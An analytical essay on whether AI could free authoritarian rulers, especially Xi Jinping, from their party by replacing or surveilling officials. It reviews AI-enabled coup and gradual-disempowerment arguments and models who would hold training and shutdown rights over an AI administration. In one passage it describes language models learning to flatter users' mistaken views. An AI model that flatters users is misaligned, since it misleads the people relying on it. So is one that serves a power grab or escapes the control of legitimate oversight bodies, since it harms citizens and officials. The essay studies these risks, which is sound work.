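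Hong Kong's civil service secretary said that technology had saved labor mostly in front-line and junior work. An AI writing tool now translates, proofreads and drafts documents that are not confidential. The government was also cutting posts to reduce a budget deficit, so the total number of posts cut does not show how many AI had made unnecessary. Cutting a post can mean leaving it empty when somebody retires.

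Governments can make large staff cuts without AI. In early 2025 Vietnam planned to eliminate about a fifth of its public jobs, mainly by merging ministries and local governments. Plans for automation also do not show how much work officials have given up. For example, Abu Dhabi, a monarchy in the United Arab Emirates, set a goal of automating all government processes by 2027.

AI's replacement of clerks is easier to see in single tasks than in headcounts, because a clerk can lose one task after another and keep the job for years. In 2017 Guangzhou introduced a system that checked applicants' faces and electronic signatures and cut the time for registering a business from three days to ten minutes. Chinese state media called the system "unmanned", as Jinghan Zeng (2020) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and China's Authoritarian Governance*.

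### Reporting from below

Reports to Beijing usually pass through several levels of officials, each of whom can make the news look better. Weber argues that AI is ending this. Cameras and other sensors send information to command centers within moments, so local officials can no longer easily play down a riot or overstate a success. Linked systems around Beijing and Shanghai cover regions with about a fifth of China's population, but news from distant places such as Tibet still goes through the bureaucracy.

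This argument is strongest for things a camera can record. A camera can show a crowd outside a bank, but not whether the bank's accounts are accurate or what the county's officials think of the party leader. Jinghan Zeng also found in 2020 that different agencies had put up dozens of cameras on the same street, often with incompatible systems, and were reluctant to share the recordings. Cities have since connected many of these cameras, but the problem shows that officials can limit what their superiors see by withholding data.

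AI also changes written reports. Futian's software analyzes thousands of complaints and drafts an account of what residents are unhappy about. Officials used to choose which complaints to emphasize, but now they start from a draft that somebody else could check against the same records. This makes problems harder to hide, although officials can still edit the draft.

Russia, a much more personalist regime than China was before Xi, has made less progress. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that only about 7 percent of the country's 15 million cameras were connected to AI as of May 2026. A division of the FSB, the domestic security service, commissioned an AI system to monitor the media, identify activists and forecast protests, but the contractor could not build a stable version.

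### Mobilizing the public and filling posts

Software now delivers some of the information that neighborhood officials give people. Futian's system texts residents and firms that qualify for a service. One doctor learned from a text that he needed to change his license registration, and did so by video in about ten minutes while in another city.

AI is closer to fully replacing people in censorship. Chinese internet companies used to employ thousands of people to catch jokes and wordplay that automatic filters missed. Users wrote "river crab", for instance, because in Chinese it sounds like "harmonization", a euphemism for censorship. According to The Insider, AI can now recognize such tricks, and people mainly train the systems and decide the hardest political cases. But most of these censors worked for private companies and had no say in the party.

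Getting people to act is harder to automate than stopping them from speaking. The political scientist Minxin Pei, whom Weber quotes, argues that the party's millions of informers and spies have mattered more to its control than cameras or AI. A neighbor at the door can persuade or frighten people in ways that a text message probably cannot.

AI seems to have its smallest role in appointments. None of the 13 uses in the 2025 guidelines concerns choosing officials, and party committees still decide who gets a post. Software can influence the choice indirectly by scoring the organizations that candidates have run or flagging their bank records. A leader can also leave a post empty and rely more on machines.

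### Replacing commanders the leader distrusts

Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, suggests that something like this may be happening in the Chinese army. By August 2026, the purges had left the military commission nearly empty. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the military's key leadership posts had permanent holders and nearly half had acting ones. Meanwhile, the military was investing heavily in AI that analyzes information and recommends decisions.

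Lim sees both as responses to Xi's doubts about his officers' competence. The idea builds on a Foreign Affairs article by Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who studied thousands of Chinese military procurement requests. They concluded that the leadership may want AI to compensate for an officer corps they describe as "weak and inexperienced".

The army's newspaper has taken the opposite position. Lim searched more than 145,000 of its articles from 2018 to mid-2026. The number that explicitly gave human commanders final authority over operations involving AI rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Their usual argument is that a machine cannot bear responsibility for a war. Lim points out that the newspaper prints only what the military commission permits, so the articles show an official position rather than what officers privately believe.

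Lim also doubts that the substitution would work, because purges damage the information that AI needs. Suppose a brigade commander sees two superiors disappear after they report bad news, and then reports that 95 percent of the brigade's vehicles work when only 70 percent do. Software that uses the report to recommend an attack will count vehicles that cannot move. Systems that rely on cameras or sonar would be less affected.

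Military regulations issued at the end of 2025 warned against "fabricated training results", so the leadership knows about false reports. None of the articles Lim examined connected false reports to the effect of purges on military AI, though Lim acknowledges that the writers may have understood the connection and been unable to publish it.

The evidence that Xi is willing to leave the posts empty is stronger now than when Lim wrote. Lim noted that one Central Committee meeting would be enough to refill the commission, but the committee met in October and left most of the seats empty. This does not show that AI is the reason. Xi may not have found officers he trusts, and the defense analyst Joel Wuthnow, whom Lim cites, expects the disruption to be temporary. There is also no direct evidence that Xi removed anyone because AI could do the work.

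### Zero Trust

Using AI to monitor officials, rather than to do their work, can weaken them even if they all keep their jobs. China tried this before language models became common. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the party's discipline bodies developed a system that its researchers called "Zero Trust". Stephen Chen (2019) describes it in his South China Morning Post article *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*.

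The system could search more than 150 protected government databases. It worked in four steps:

1. It mapped an official's relatives, friends and other connections.
2. It looked for unusual events, such as a jump in savings, a new car or a bid for a government contract in one of their names.
3. It calculated the chance that the event involved corruption.
4. If the result passed a set level, it alerted the authorities, who checked the case.

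It could also compare records from different sources. If a village had received money for a road, for example, the system could use satellite images to see whether the road existed.

From 2012 until early 2019, Zero Trust caught 8,721 officials for offenses such as embezzlement and nepotism. Some went to prison, but most kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. Those 8,721 were about 0.6 percent of the estimated 1.4 million people the party disciplined over roughly the same years. The system ran in 30 counties and cities, about 1 percent of the country's total, so these figures are not evidence that it caught officials at an unusually high rate.

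The 30 places were mostly poor and far from the centers of power. One researcher said this was meant to avoid large-scale resistance, especially from the most powerful officials. Even so, several places in Hunan province, including Mayang county and Huaihua city, stopped using the system. A researcher said they "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". The local governments did not comment, so this explanation comes only from people who built the system.

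Other problems were easier to confirm. The system could not explain its conclusions well, and some officials questioned whether any law allowed a computer to search the databases. A discipline official in Jiangxi province said that no officials wanted to hand over the data, though with some pressure they usually did. Zhang Yi, a discipline official in a part of Hunan that still used the system, said that humans always made the final decision.

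### What followed Zero Trust

By 2026 the central leadership was openly promoting such tools. Yang (2026) reports in *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* that a January meeting of the party's discipline commission called for a digital system of inspection and supervision. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* describes national guidelines on using AI in public tenders. It also reports that investigators in Zhejiang province detained Feng Jiang, who managed state assets, after AI flagged several projects. He had taken hundreds of thousands of yuan from bidders to bribe members of the committees that judged the bids.

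Many of the newer systems search for one kind of offense. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: AI Enlisted in PRC Efforts at Anti-Corruption*, translates an essay by Lü Jingsheng that collects examples:

- In Xuyong county, software compared nearly ten years of data on rural projects and found 35 suspicious winning bids. Investigators opened cases against seven people.
- In Yuechi county, an alert showed that a nursing home was spending 20 percent more per poor resident than the county average. Its deputy director had invented care subsidies.
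- In the city of Jingmen, 43 data models flagged more than 3,900 suspicious entries, which produced 85 leads.

Lü advocates these systems and chooses successful examples. Even in the Jingmen figures, only about one flag in 46 became a lead, which is not yet a proven offense, and people had to deal with the other flags.

Language models now help with the investigations themselves. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025), published by the Singapore institute RSIS, reports that investigators in the city of Suihua used DeepSeek's model in March 2025 to find three dead people who were still receiving old-age subsidies. In another case, the model traced bribes through 20 shell companies in 72 hours, a job that would have taken three months by hand. Southeast University has built a model for discipline work that can assist at every stage, from the first complaint to the final review.

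These cases mostly involve people such as village accountants and local managers. A system in Chongqing, a city with the rank of a province, monitors 255 higher-level bodies, the party committees and leading party groups in districts, government departments, state companies and universities. Xue Peng (2026) says in *科技赋能政治监督*, an article in the discipline commission's newspaper, that 27 agencies supply the data, including audits, inspections and information on appointments. The software uses the data to calculate an index of each organization's "political ecology" and issues warnings by level of risk. By the time of the article, it had sent 323 warnings and led to orders to correct 3,018 problems.

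Xue calls the system "smart" and "digital" but does not mention AI, and much of it may be ordinary software that adds up scores. Officials choose the indicators and their weights and write many of the assessments that go into the index, so a biased inspector's opinion can look like a neutral number. The system is led by the city's party committee, which it does not score. Cowhig writes that the effect of all these tools depends on who controls the data and decides what counts as abnormal.

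### False alarms and missed plots

Any system that estimates risk needs a threshold for action. A low threshold flags many innocent people, and a high one misses some of the guilty. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian 2026) calls this the autocrat's "calibration dilemma". The paper is mainly about the surveillance of citizens, but the same trade-off applies to officials.

Suppose software examines 100,000 officials and correctly identifies 99 percent of the guilty and 99 percent of the innocent. The table uses invented numbers for a common offense and a rare one.

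| What the software looks for | Officials actually involved | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribery | 10,000 | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| A plot against the leader | 10 | About 10 | About 1,000 | 1% |

The same software is therefore useful for detecting bribery but nearly useless on its own for detecting a plot. A leader could investigate all of the roughly one thousand people flagged for plotting, but that would frighten many loyal officials.

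Anastasopoulos and Lian overstate their case when they argue that better AI cannot solve the problem, because more accurate software would raise fewer false alarms. If the software were right 99.99 percent of the time, it would wrongly flag about 10 officials instead of 1,000, and half of the flags would be right. But that accuracy would be very hard to reach in detecting plots, because there are few past cases to learn from and plotters try to look like everybody else.

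People also adapt once they know what a system measures. If Yuechi's software had issued alerts only when spending was at least 20 percent above average, a thief could have avoided them by keeping spending 19 percent above average. Local officials may distort the data by hiding incidents when their superiors want stability, or by exaggerating threats when their superiors want vigilance.

China's Covid health codes show how officials can misuse a system that works as designed. The codes used green, yellow and red to show whether a person could travel or enter public places. In 2022, during a banking scandal in Henan province, local officials reportedly changed depositors' data to turn their codes red and keep them from traveling to a protest. The software then restricted the depositors as it would anyone with a red code.

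## The argument that AI would free a ruler from the party

In China in late 2026, officials still approve most of what AI drafts for them, and party committees still decide who gets a post. Some researchers expect governments eventually to need far fewer officials, and argue that this would make rulers much harder to restrain. Applied to a ruling party, the argument has five premises:

1. Officials restrain a ruler because together they can withhold their work or support.
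2. They have this power because they are hard to replace.
3. AI can replace them.
4. The AI obeys the ruler.
5. The ruler can make the change before the officials react.

If all five hold, the result is *hollowing out*, in which a party keeps its posts and meetings but its officials can no longer make a ruler comply. The Politburo and the Central Committee would still meet and vote, but the ruler would have no reason to fear them.

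### Who makes the argument

The fullest version of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which defends the first four premises. It starts by observing that even dictators rely on other people, citing Svolik's 2012 book. Government employees can use discretion in carrying out orders, refuse them, or tell outsiders about them. The paper gives the example of the "Saturday Night Massacre" of 1973, when two senior American officials left office because they would not fire the prosecutor investigating President Richard Nixon. A head of state who replaced such people with loyal AI would remove that check.

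Davidson and his co-authors have in mind AI that surpasses the best human experts and can control robots that do soldiers' work. In April 2025 they described such AI as far beyond the systems of the time. AI has improved a great deal since, but no system yet does the whole job of a provincial party secretary.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anybody plans to seize power. They argue that states serve people partly because states cannot function without them. Even a totalitarian government needs people in its security forces, and those people can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. They expect that governments will still want to automate, to keep up with rival countries, save money and gain control. Human officials build followings of their own, whereas AI systems that a government successfully controls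 "do not form independent power bases". This account supports the first three premises and does not need the fifth, because officials can lose their leverage slowly, without anyone having to act faster than they do.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, makes the point about dictators more briefly. A dictator needs a coalition to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and its members can abandon or overthrow the dictator. If AI performed the key functions of the state on the dictator's commands, the dictator would no longer need the coalition. The paper also supports the fifth premise in general terms, arguing that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while human institutions kept their old pace.

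All three works are about states in general, so applying the argument to a ruling party is an inference. Davidson and his co-authors say their account of the danger covers autocracies as well as democracies, although their remedies are meant for democracies. In a ruling party, the people who matter most are the few hundred senior officials who could remove a general secretary, and they do very little of the work that AI does now.

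### Xi did not need AI

Xi Jinping removed the limits on his own rule without replacing officials with AI. When China's legislature abolished the presidential term limit in 2018, people still did nearly all the work of the state. *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* cites a state media figure of more than 50 million people on the government payroll in 2016, and analysts' estimates of over 64 million. These workers could have brought the country to a halt, but there was no sign they tried. If the ability to withhold work restrains a ruler, it should have restrained Xi.

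A defender of the argument can reply that the ability to stop work may be necessary for restraining a ruler but isn't enough, because officials also need to act together. They have to find out who else would join, and Xi has made that dangerous.

This reply is sound, since AI cannot take away the power to threaten a ruler with removal if Chinese officials have already lost it, as they seem to have. But AI could still take away their remaining ability to carry out orders slowly or badly, and it could make the party less likely to recover its power. Mao attacked the party far more violently than Xi has, yet many of the officials he purged returned to power after his death, probably in part because the country needed experienced people to run it. A government that ran on software would have needed them less.

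Vietnam's officials have more to lose. In 2024 they still had enough influence to make To Lam give up one of his two posts.

There is some evidence that people can defeat those who control the army by refusing to cooperate. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because people throughout society were so dissatisfied. The officers had the weapons but needed other people to keep the country working, and Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI might have replaced them. The example supports the first premise, though the pressure came from society at large and not from a party's senior officials.

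### Votes and personal standing

Few members of a Central Committee do routine administrative work such as processing permits. Their power comes from their seats and rank. In June 1957 the members of the Soviet Central Committee voted to keep Khrushchev in office, without having to stop any work. On this view, even if AI did every clerk's job in the country, a vote to dismiss the general secretary would count for as much as before.

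A vote removes a leader only if other people act on it. Suppose 150 of the 205 full members of China's Central Committee vote to dismiss a general secretary who refuses to leave. The guards have to stop taking his orders, the state news agency has to announce the result, and provincial offices have to report to someone else. People in these jobs can each decide whom to obey, but if software does the jobs and keeps accepting the old leader's instructions, he stays in power despite the vote.

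The objection is stronger for officials whose influence does not come from their current job. Software that ran every ministry on Hua Guofeng's orders would not have given him the personal standing that let Deng Xiaoping defeat him. China's present leaders depend more on their offices, so AI could weaken their influence more easily than it could have weakened that of Deng's generation.

Rulers have replaced officials throughout history, so the difficulty of replacing them does not fully explain the party's check on a ruler either. Khrushchev replaced officials on a large scale, and some people he had promoted still helped to remove him. A ruler could replace any one official, but only with another official. Whoever runs a province learns its secrets, hires its staff and collects favors, and so becomes someone the ruler has to worry about.

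Kulveit and colleagues' remark about power bases matters here because AI would change the position of officials as a group only if it could run the province without giving anybody the influence that comes with running it. A new official who controlled the software might be as dangerous to the ruler as the old one.

### What a ruler still needs a party for

Even very capable AI might not replace everything a party does for its leader. Sania and colleagues review research that describes authoritarian rulers using institutions to manage the people around them, rather than treating institutions as obstacles. They also cite Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor, who identify legitimation (efforts to make the public see the regime as rightful) as one way autocrats survive.

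A party gives a general secretary a recognized claim to the job, posts to hand out, and a way to settle who comes next. Davidson accepts part of this. In the AXRP interview, he says that even a president with an army of loyal robots would probably avoid unnecessary force, because being seen as a legitimate leader would still be useful.

The need for legitimacy and patronage gives a ruler good reason to keep a party, but not to let it refuse orders. Mobutu's party in Zaire gave him a claim to national support and plenty of posts to distribute, and its officials could not restrain him. A well-paid post can buy an official's loyalty even if the official no longer decides anything. The need for legitimacy and patronage may therefore explain why a ruler would strip a party of its power instead of abolishing it.

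Kulveit and colleagues compare AI-run states with "rentier" states, which live on oil or similar income. Rentier governments depend less on taxes, so their citizens have less influence over them. The comparison is helpful, but oil money has not freed rulers from the people close to them. They still spend some of it on keeping social elites and the military loyal, because they need people to command the army and run the administration. AI would have to take over that work before the payments became optional.

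Succession is the hardest of the party's jobs to replace with AI. Software can go on following a dead ruler's instructions, but a country still needs someone with the authority to give new ones. Davidson and colleagues suggest that coup leaders might use AI to pursue their goals indefinitely, which is much more speculative than automating an office. Unless that became possible, senior officials would regain some influence whenever a ruler became ill or died, though they might not be able to use it, as Guinea's politicians found when Sékou Touré died. A ruler therefore has a reason to leave some officials with real power if he wants the regime to last, but not if he cares only about the next fifteen years.

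A ruler who needs fewer officials may come to rely more on other people. Kaire (2026) suggests in *Strong economies, strongman leaders* that China's AI industry could give Xi new allies. The state promotes companies that follow Xi's priorities and has disciplined more independent entrepreneurs. One of his closest allies leads the commission that oversees science and technology. People who owe their success to the leader could become an alternative base of support and weaken the established elite. Kaire says nobody yet knows how far this goes. If he is right, AI could strengthen a ruler against the party even before it replaces any officials.

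AI's effect on ordinary citizens could strengthen party officials. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, partly because it will leave them with many redundant and disaffected citizens. A ruler who feared unrest would need more help from the party and the police, and they could ask for more in return. But they would have this leverage only while people staffed the police. Von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) argues nearly the opposite, that AI could give autocrats a military advantage that makes coups less likely and could improve their handling of information, a traditional weakness. Both forecasts are about systems that do not exist yet, and they differ largely because von Knebel assumes that a ruler can control the new forces.

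### Whether officials would see it coming

Officials can notice when a ruler is making them unnecessary. In the Soviet Union, for example, officials helped defeat a computer system that threatened their position.

In the early 1960s the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov began work on OGAS, a civilian network that would gather data on the whole economy, including the workforce and production levels. By 1970 his plan was ready for the Politburo, and Brezhnev and Kosygin had promised to support it, according to the New East Digital Archive. BBC's *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) reports that officials opposed the plan because they worried about the balance of power between their ministries. Colonel Anatoly Kitov separately proposed letting military computer centers process economic data in peacetime. Gerovitch recounts in *Computer Networks in the Soviet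 Union* that the military did not want to share its facilities.

None of the Soviet attempts to build a nationwide civilian network succeeded. Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation*, blames unregulated competition among self-interested institutions and bureaucrats. The ministries did adopt computers, but each set up its own system to protect its power, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *The peculiar history of computers in the Soviet Union*. By 1985 the economic agencies were producing 800 billion documents a year, about 3,000 for every citizen.

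This is good evidence that officials can block a technology even when the two most senior leaders have promised to back it. It is weaker evidence about a ruler who wants to escape from the party. Brezhnev had kept his position by leaving officials alone, so he had little reason to fight them over a network. Some obstacles were also technical. The ministries' separate systems suggest that officials mainly resist computer systems that somebody else controls.

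One reason officials might not resist is that the change could be slow and useful. In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar stressed gradual changes that concentrate power, whereas many others focus on deliberate grabs such as military coups. A section chief whose staff can draft minutes faster benefits immediately. Party officials as a group lose a little leverage, but the loss is spread over thousands of people and many years, so nobody has much reason to object.

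A ruler can also offer officials something in return for accepting the change. Kaire argues that leaders who opened their economies had to reassure powerful insiders, who feared that new business owners and opposition politicians would push them aside. Mexico's presidents reassured them partly by repressing an opposition they had long tolerated. The PRI's elite saw the threat clearly and was strong enough to demand concessions, but it did not stop the reforms. Party officials who faced automation might likewise settle for pensions, protected titles or a harsher line against the party's critics, and much of the burden would fall on other people.

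Speed could matter too, though whom it would help is less clear. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the last century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours. At that pace, a Central Committee that met once a year would face ten years of change between meetings. But a ruler also depends on slow human institutions to buy AI software, test it and put it into thousands of offices. Davidson and his co-authors point out that a war or another emergency could lead a government to skip some of these steps.

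Once AI can replace officials, their usual forms of protest become much less effective. In one of Forethought's hypothetical scenarios, a popular president announces that AI will work throughout the executive branch and put presidential directives first. Officials resign, and the president replaces them with loyal AI. Resignation normally hurts a leader who needs people to do the work, but in this scenario it opens up posts that the president already wanted to empty.

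The claim that a ruler could replace officials before they reacted is therefore doubtful if the replacement is sudden, because that would give them a warning and a common grievance, much as Khrushchev gave his officials in 1962. The claim is more plausible if the replacement is slow, because officials could notice every step but consider none worth the risk of acting.

### Replacing, watching and shrinking the ranks

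A ruler could weaken officials with AI in three ways, and only one of them requires AI to do senior officials' jobs.

| Route | What officials lose | What the AI must do | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace officials | The power to stop the state's work | Run offices reliably | When offices can manage without them |
| Watch officials | The chance to organize in secret | Find unusual contacts, payments or messages | As soon as officials fear it |
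| Shrink junior posts | Future leaders with experience and followers | Handle routine office work | Over two or three decades |

Watching officials requires the least advanced AI. Yang reports that the party's discipline commission already promotes AI for finding corruption. Records of officials' relatives, friends and money could also help investigators look for disloyalty. Davidson and his co-authors note that governments often have legal powers they do not fully use because they lack the staff. Cheap AI labor would let a leader use those powers selectively against opponents.

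AI could also reduce the risk that the people who watch officials for a ruler will join a plot, as the head of the KGB did in 1964. Software would not join one out of ambition or fear for its career, but the people who ran it still could. For now, Chinese investigators check what the software finds, so a ruler who used it would still have to trust them.

Software that is poor at identifying plots could still prevent them. In the AXRP interview, Davidson describes Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly try to end up on the winning side. Their beliefs about each other's intentions can therefore decide the result. A politician thinking of sounding out a colleague is in a similar position. If both believe the ruler would probably find out, neither will speak first, even if the software would have missed the conversation. Similarly, officials who wrongly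 believed AI could do their jobs might give in to a ruler who still needed them.

The loss of junior posts would take much longer to matter. Lower posts are where future provincial secretaries learn the work, meet their allies and attract followers. In Hong Kong, planned job cuts already fall more heavily on junior posts than on senior ones. If a party hired a tenth as many young administrators, it would have far fewer experienced politicians thirty years later, and a leader could know most of them personally.

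In the meantime, this route could make life more dangerous for the ruler. In the earlier example based on Magaloni's model, a guaranteed career was worth 32.7 to an official and a conspiracy, without a term limit, was worth 20. If automation stopped posts from growing in value, the career would be worth 18. Ambitious officials would then do better to conspire, even if they fully trusted the party to keep its promises.

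*Survivor Governance* (2025), a little-known working paper, argues that when AI shrinks a government, the officials who remain gain authority, whether or not they are the best people for the job. It also predicts fewer chances for promotion. Members of a smaller group would also have less reason to wait for someone else to act. A ruler who automated half the government could therefore have more reason to fear each remaining colleague, unless the ruler alone controlled the software.

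### The power grab with an obedient AI

The earlier example of a power grab can show how replacing officials and watching them would affect their decision to resist. As before, they resist if their chance of success, *p*, is greater than the fraction of their position they would keep by giving in. *p* = *k* × *q*, where *k* is the share of state institutions run by officials who would join and *q* is the chance that the plan stays secret.

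Suppose AI that obeys the ruler takes over half the work in every part of the state. Officials who would have joined now control half as much, so *k* falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Or suppose AI does none of their work but watches them, which reduces *q* from 0.9 to 0.6.

| Situation | *k* | *q* | *p* | Response to a grab that leaves 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.72 | Resist |
| AI does half of all work | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | Give in |
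| AI watches officials | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.48 | Give in |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 | Give in |

Either change is enough to end resistance. With both, the ruler could take three-quarters of the officials' position and they would still be better off accepting the loss than resisting.

If *q* stays at 0.9, officials give in once *k* falls below 0.67, which would happen if AI took over about a sixth of the work. If AI reduced *k* by 2 percent a year, this would take ten years. Instead of weakening officials through small power grabs, the ruler could wait while offices adopted useful software, and would break no rule until the end.

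Surveillance also has a threshold. If *k* stays at 0.8, officials give in once *q* falls below 0.75. Something like this may have happened in China before 2018, when officials still ran the state but could not safely talk to one another about the leader.

These figures show the direction of the pressure but not its strength in a real party, because nobody has measured *k* or *q* for one. The example also assumes that officials notice the change only when the power grab comes. If they expected automation to leave them with 0.4 of their position, they would do better to fight at the start, when they would have a 72 percent chance of keeping everything. A ruler could then be in the most danger when announcing a large AI program.

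A more serious weakness is that *k* counts all institutions equally. The KGB was a small part of the Soviet state, but in 1964 its support mattered more than the support of a dozen economic ministries would have. AI could issue every permit in a country and hardly affect *p* if people still guarded the leader and commanded the troops near the capital. If AI took over only those few jobs, *p* might fall almost to zero even if millions of clerks kept theirs.

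The fall in *k* also depends on the AI obeying the ruler. If the software in each province obeyed the provincial secretary instead, *k* would remain at 0.8 even with no clerks left. The secretaries might become stronger, because they could stop a province's work without persuading anybody to join them.

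## Whom an AI administration would obey

The argument that AI would free a ruler from the party depends on the AI obeying the ruler. A government could instead set it up to obey another person, whoever holds a particular office, a committee, or a written rule.

The choice would matter most in a dispute, for example if China's Central Committee voted to dismiss a general secretary who refused to leave. Whether the AI obeyed the committee or the general secretary would depend on how its builders had set it up.

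### Access, training and shutdown rights

Control over an AI system consists of at least three rights. People with access rights can give it orders. People with training rights can change how it behaves, including whose orders it accepts. People with shutdown rights can stop it.

| Master | Who would hold the rights | What the AI would do in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| A person | The leader holds all three, usually through a few aides | Follow the leader, even after a valid dismissal |
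| An office | The current general secretary gives orders, and a technical agency trains the AI and can stop it | Follow the old leader until somebody records that the post has changed hands |
| A committee | A majority must approve major orders, retraining and shutdown | Follow the Central Committee |
| A written rule | Officials give orders within the rule, only the body that can amend the rule can approve retraining, and several bodies can each stop the AI | Follow whichever order the rule allows, or stop work if the rule is unclear |

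Tying the AI to an office may be a reasonable compromise, since a party could then change its leader without changing its software, though somebody would still have to enter the new leader's name. If that job belonged to the General Office, which handles the Chinese leadership's documents, one aide there who was loyal to a dismissed leader could keep him in charge.

A leader can also present personal loyalty as loyalty to the office. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)*, Davidson imagines an American president arguing that a robot army should naturally follow his instructions because he is commander in chief. Davidson thinks this arrangement would violate the principles of the constitution, but he is not sure it would be illegal, because nobody has legislated for such technology.

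A committee could control AI through digital signatures. The software might, for example, accept a major order only if 103 of the Central Committee's 205 full members had signed it. The technology for this exists, but a leader who controlled the police could arrest members or force them to sign. The Politburo can also expel members between meetings, so a leader who controlled it could remove opponents from the committee. In October 2026, 43 of the 205 seats were empty.

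The right to train the AI is probably the most important of the three over time. If the committee approved every major order but the leader's staff trained each new version of the software, they could train the next one to ignore the committee. Soviet politicians made a similar mistake in 1953, when they thought Malenkov's post as premier mattered most and left Khrushchev with the party post that influenced officials' careers.

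### The power grab with a different master

In the earlier example of a power grab, officials resist when their chance of success, *p*, is above 0.6. *p* is the chance that their plan stays secret multiplied by *k*, the share of state institutions on their side. If AI that obeys the ruler does half of all work, *k* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, while the chance of secrecy stays at 0.9. *p* therefore falls from 0.72 to 0.36, and the officials give in.

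If the AI obeys the committee and the committee sides with the officials, the officials gain control of the AI's half of the work and keep control of 80 percent of the other half. *k* is then 0.5 + (0.8 × 0.5), or 0.9.

If the AI instead stops working for both sides, only the human half counts. The officials control 0.4 of the remaining 0.5, so *k* stays at 0.8.

| Whom the AI obeys | *k* | *p* | Response to a grab that leaves 0.6 |
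|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler | 0.4 | 0.36 | Give in |
| Neither side | 0.8 | 0.72 | Resist |
| The committee | 0.9 | 0.81 | Resist |

AI that obeys the committee makes the officials stronger than they were before automation. They would fight the ruler over any loss of more than 19 percent of their position, compared with 28 percent without AI.

The officials cannot be certain, however, that the committee will take their side. If it backs the ruler, the AI does too, and *p* falls to 0.36. If *c* is the chance that the committee supports the officials, their overall chance of success is 0.81*c* + 0.36(1 − *c*), which is above 0.6 only if *c* is greater than about 0.53. The officials would therefore resist only if they thought the committee was more likely than not to support them, and in China today they would have little reason to think so.

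The figure for neutral AI may be too high. If half the government stopped, pensions and hospital payments might stop too, and the public could blame whoever had started the dispute. A ruler with loyal soldiers could also wait longer than a group of officials.

### What Chinese rules leave open

China's main rules for AI models govern what the models produce. The government's 2023 interim measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values". The measures also ban content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The article with these requirements mentions the state and the socialist system, but not the party or its leader. The measures mainly cover services for the public, so they are a poor guide to the software used inside a ministry.

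The 2025 guidelines on AI in government tell counties and lower levels of government to use the models of the government above them. This moves control upward but does not settle who should control the AI at the top.

The party constitution would not settle that either. It forbids any member to decide a major issue alone, which favors the committee, but it also obliges every member to uphold Xi's "core position". If the Central Committee voted against Xi, an AI trained to apply the constitution would find support in it for both sides.

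This uncertainty may suit the leadership. As long as officials approve what the AI drafts, nobody has to write down whose orders would count in a dispute. A fully automated ministry would need rules for this in advance, and trying to write them could cause a struggle within the party.

### Emperors and the people who drafted for them

A ruler who formally controls the AI may still lose real power by relying on its work. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that a ruler can keep the right to decide while power passes to whoever filters the reports and drafts the decisions. Niu draws on three episodes from imperial China and compares each with a part of modern AI systems.

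The Ming case most closely resembles that of a leader who wants to escape his party. In 1380 the Hongwu Emperor abolished the post of prime minister to take all executive power himself. But one person could not answer all the documents from the provinces, so a new group of secretaries began attaching a proposed reply to each. Only the emperor could approve a reply, but writing a different one took much more effort than accepting the draft. According to the official Ming history, which Niu quotes, emperors approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

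A leader who reads AI drafts would face the same temptation. Approving a twenty-page proposal on provincial budgets takes a moment, but to check it, the leader or an aide would have to find the original figures and repeat the analysis.

In the Tang dynasty, the people who carried documents gained power. After the An Lushan Rebellion in the eighth century, emperors used palace eunuchs as messengers to send military orders faster than the regular bureaucracy could. The eunuchs gradually gained the authority to decide which reports went first, so they could influence policy without forging anything. If a report of famine reached the emperor only after he had approved a military campaign, for instance, it could not affect his decision. Niu compares the eunuchs to software that searches a large archive and passes only the few documents it ranks highest to the AI or its user.

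The Qin case is about officials' fear of contradicting a powerful chancellor. Zhao Gao presented a deer to the emperor, called it a horse and watched how the other officials responded. He later had those who had called it a deer prosecuted. Niu compares this case to language models that learn from human ratings. People tend to reward answers they agree with, so a model can learn to support a user's mistaken opinion. A general secretary who asked such a model whether his favorite policy was working might get a well-written answer saying that it was, even if it was failing.

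These cases are good evidence that a ruler who replaces one group of powerful officials can come to depend on another. The comparison with AI is weaker because Zhao Gao and the eunuchs wanted power and knew how to use it. A program that ranks documents badly could mislead a ruler without giving anybody else control. But if someone deliberately set the ranking, that person would have the kind of power a chancellor had.

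Niu also presents statistics on ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024. When a country's online public services improved, it became less likely to appear in a public database of AI failures the following year. The result was significant at the 5 percent level in only one of two tests, which relied on 48 observations from six countries. Niu accepts that the data cannot distinguish governments that hide failures from governments that have fewer. The data also do not measure who holds power, so they add little to the historical argument.

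### Harari's warning to dictators

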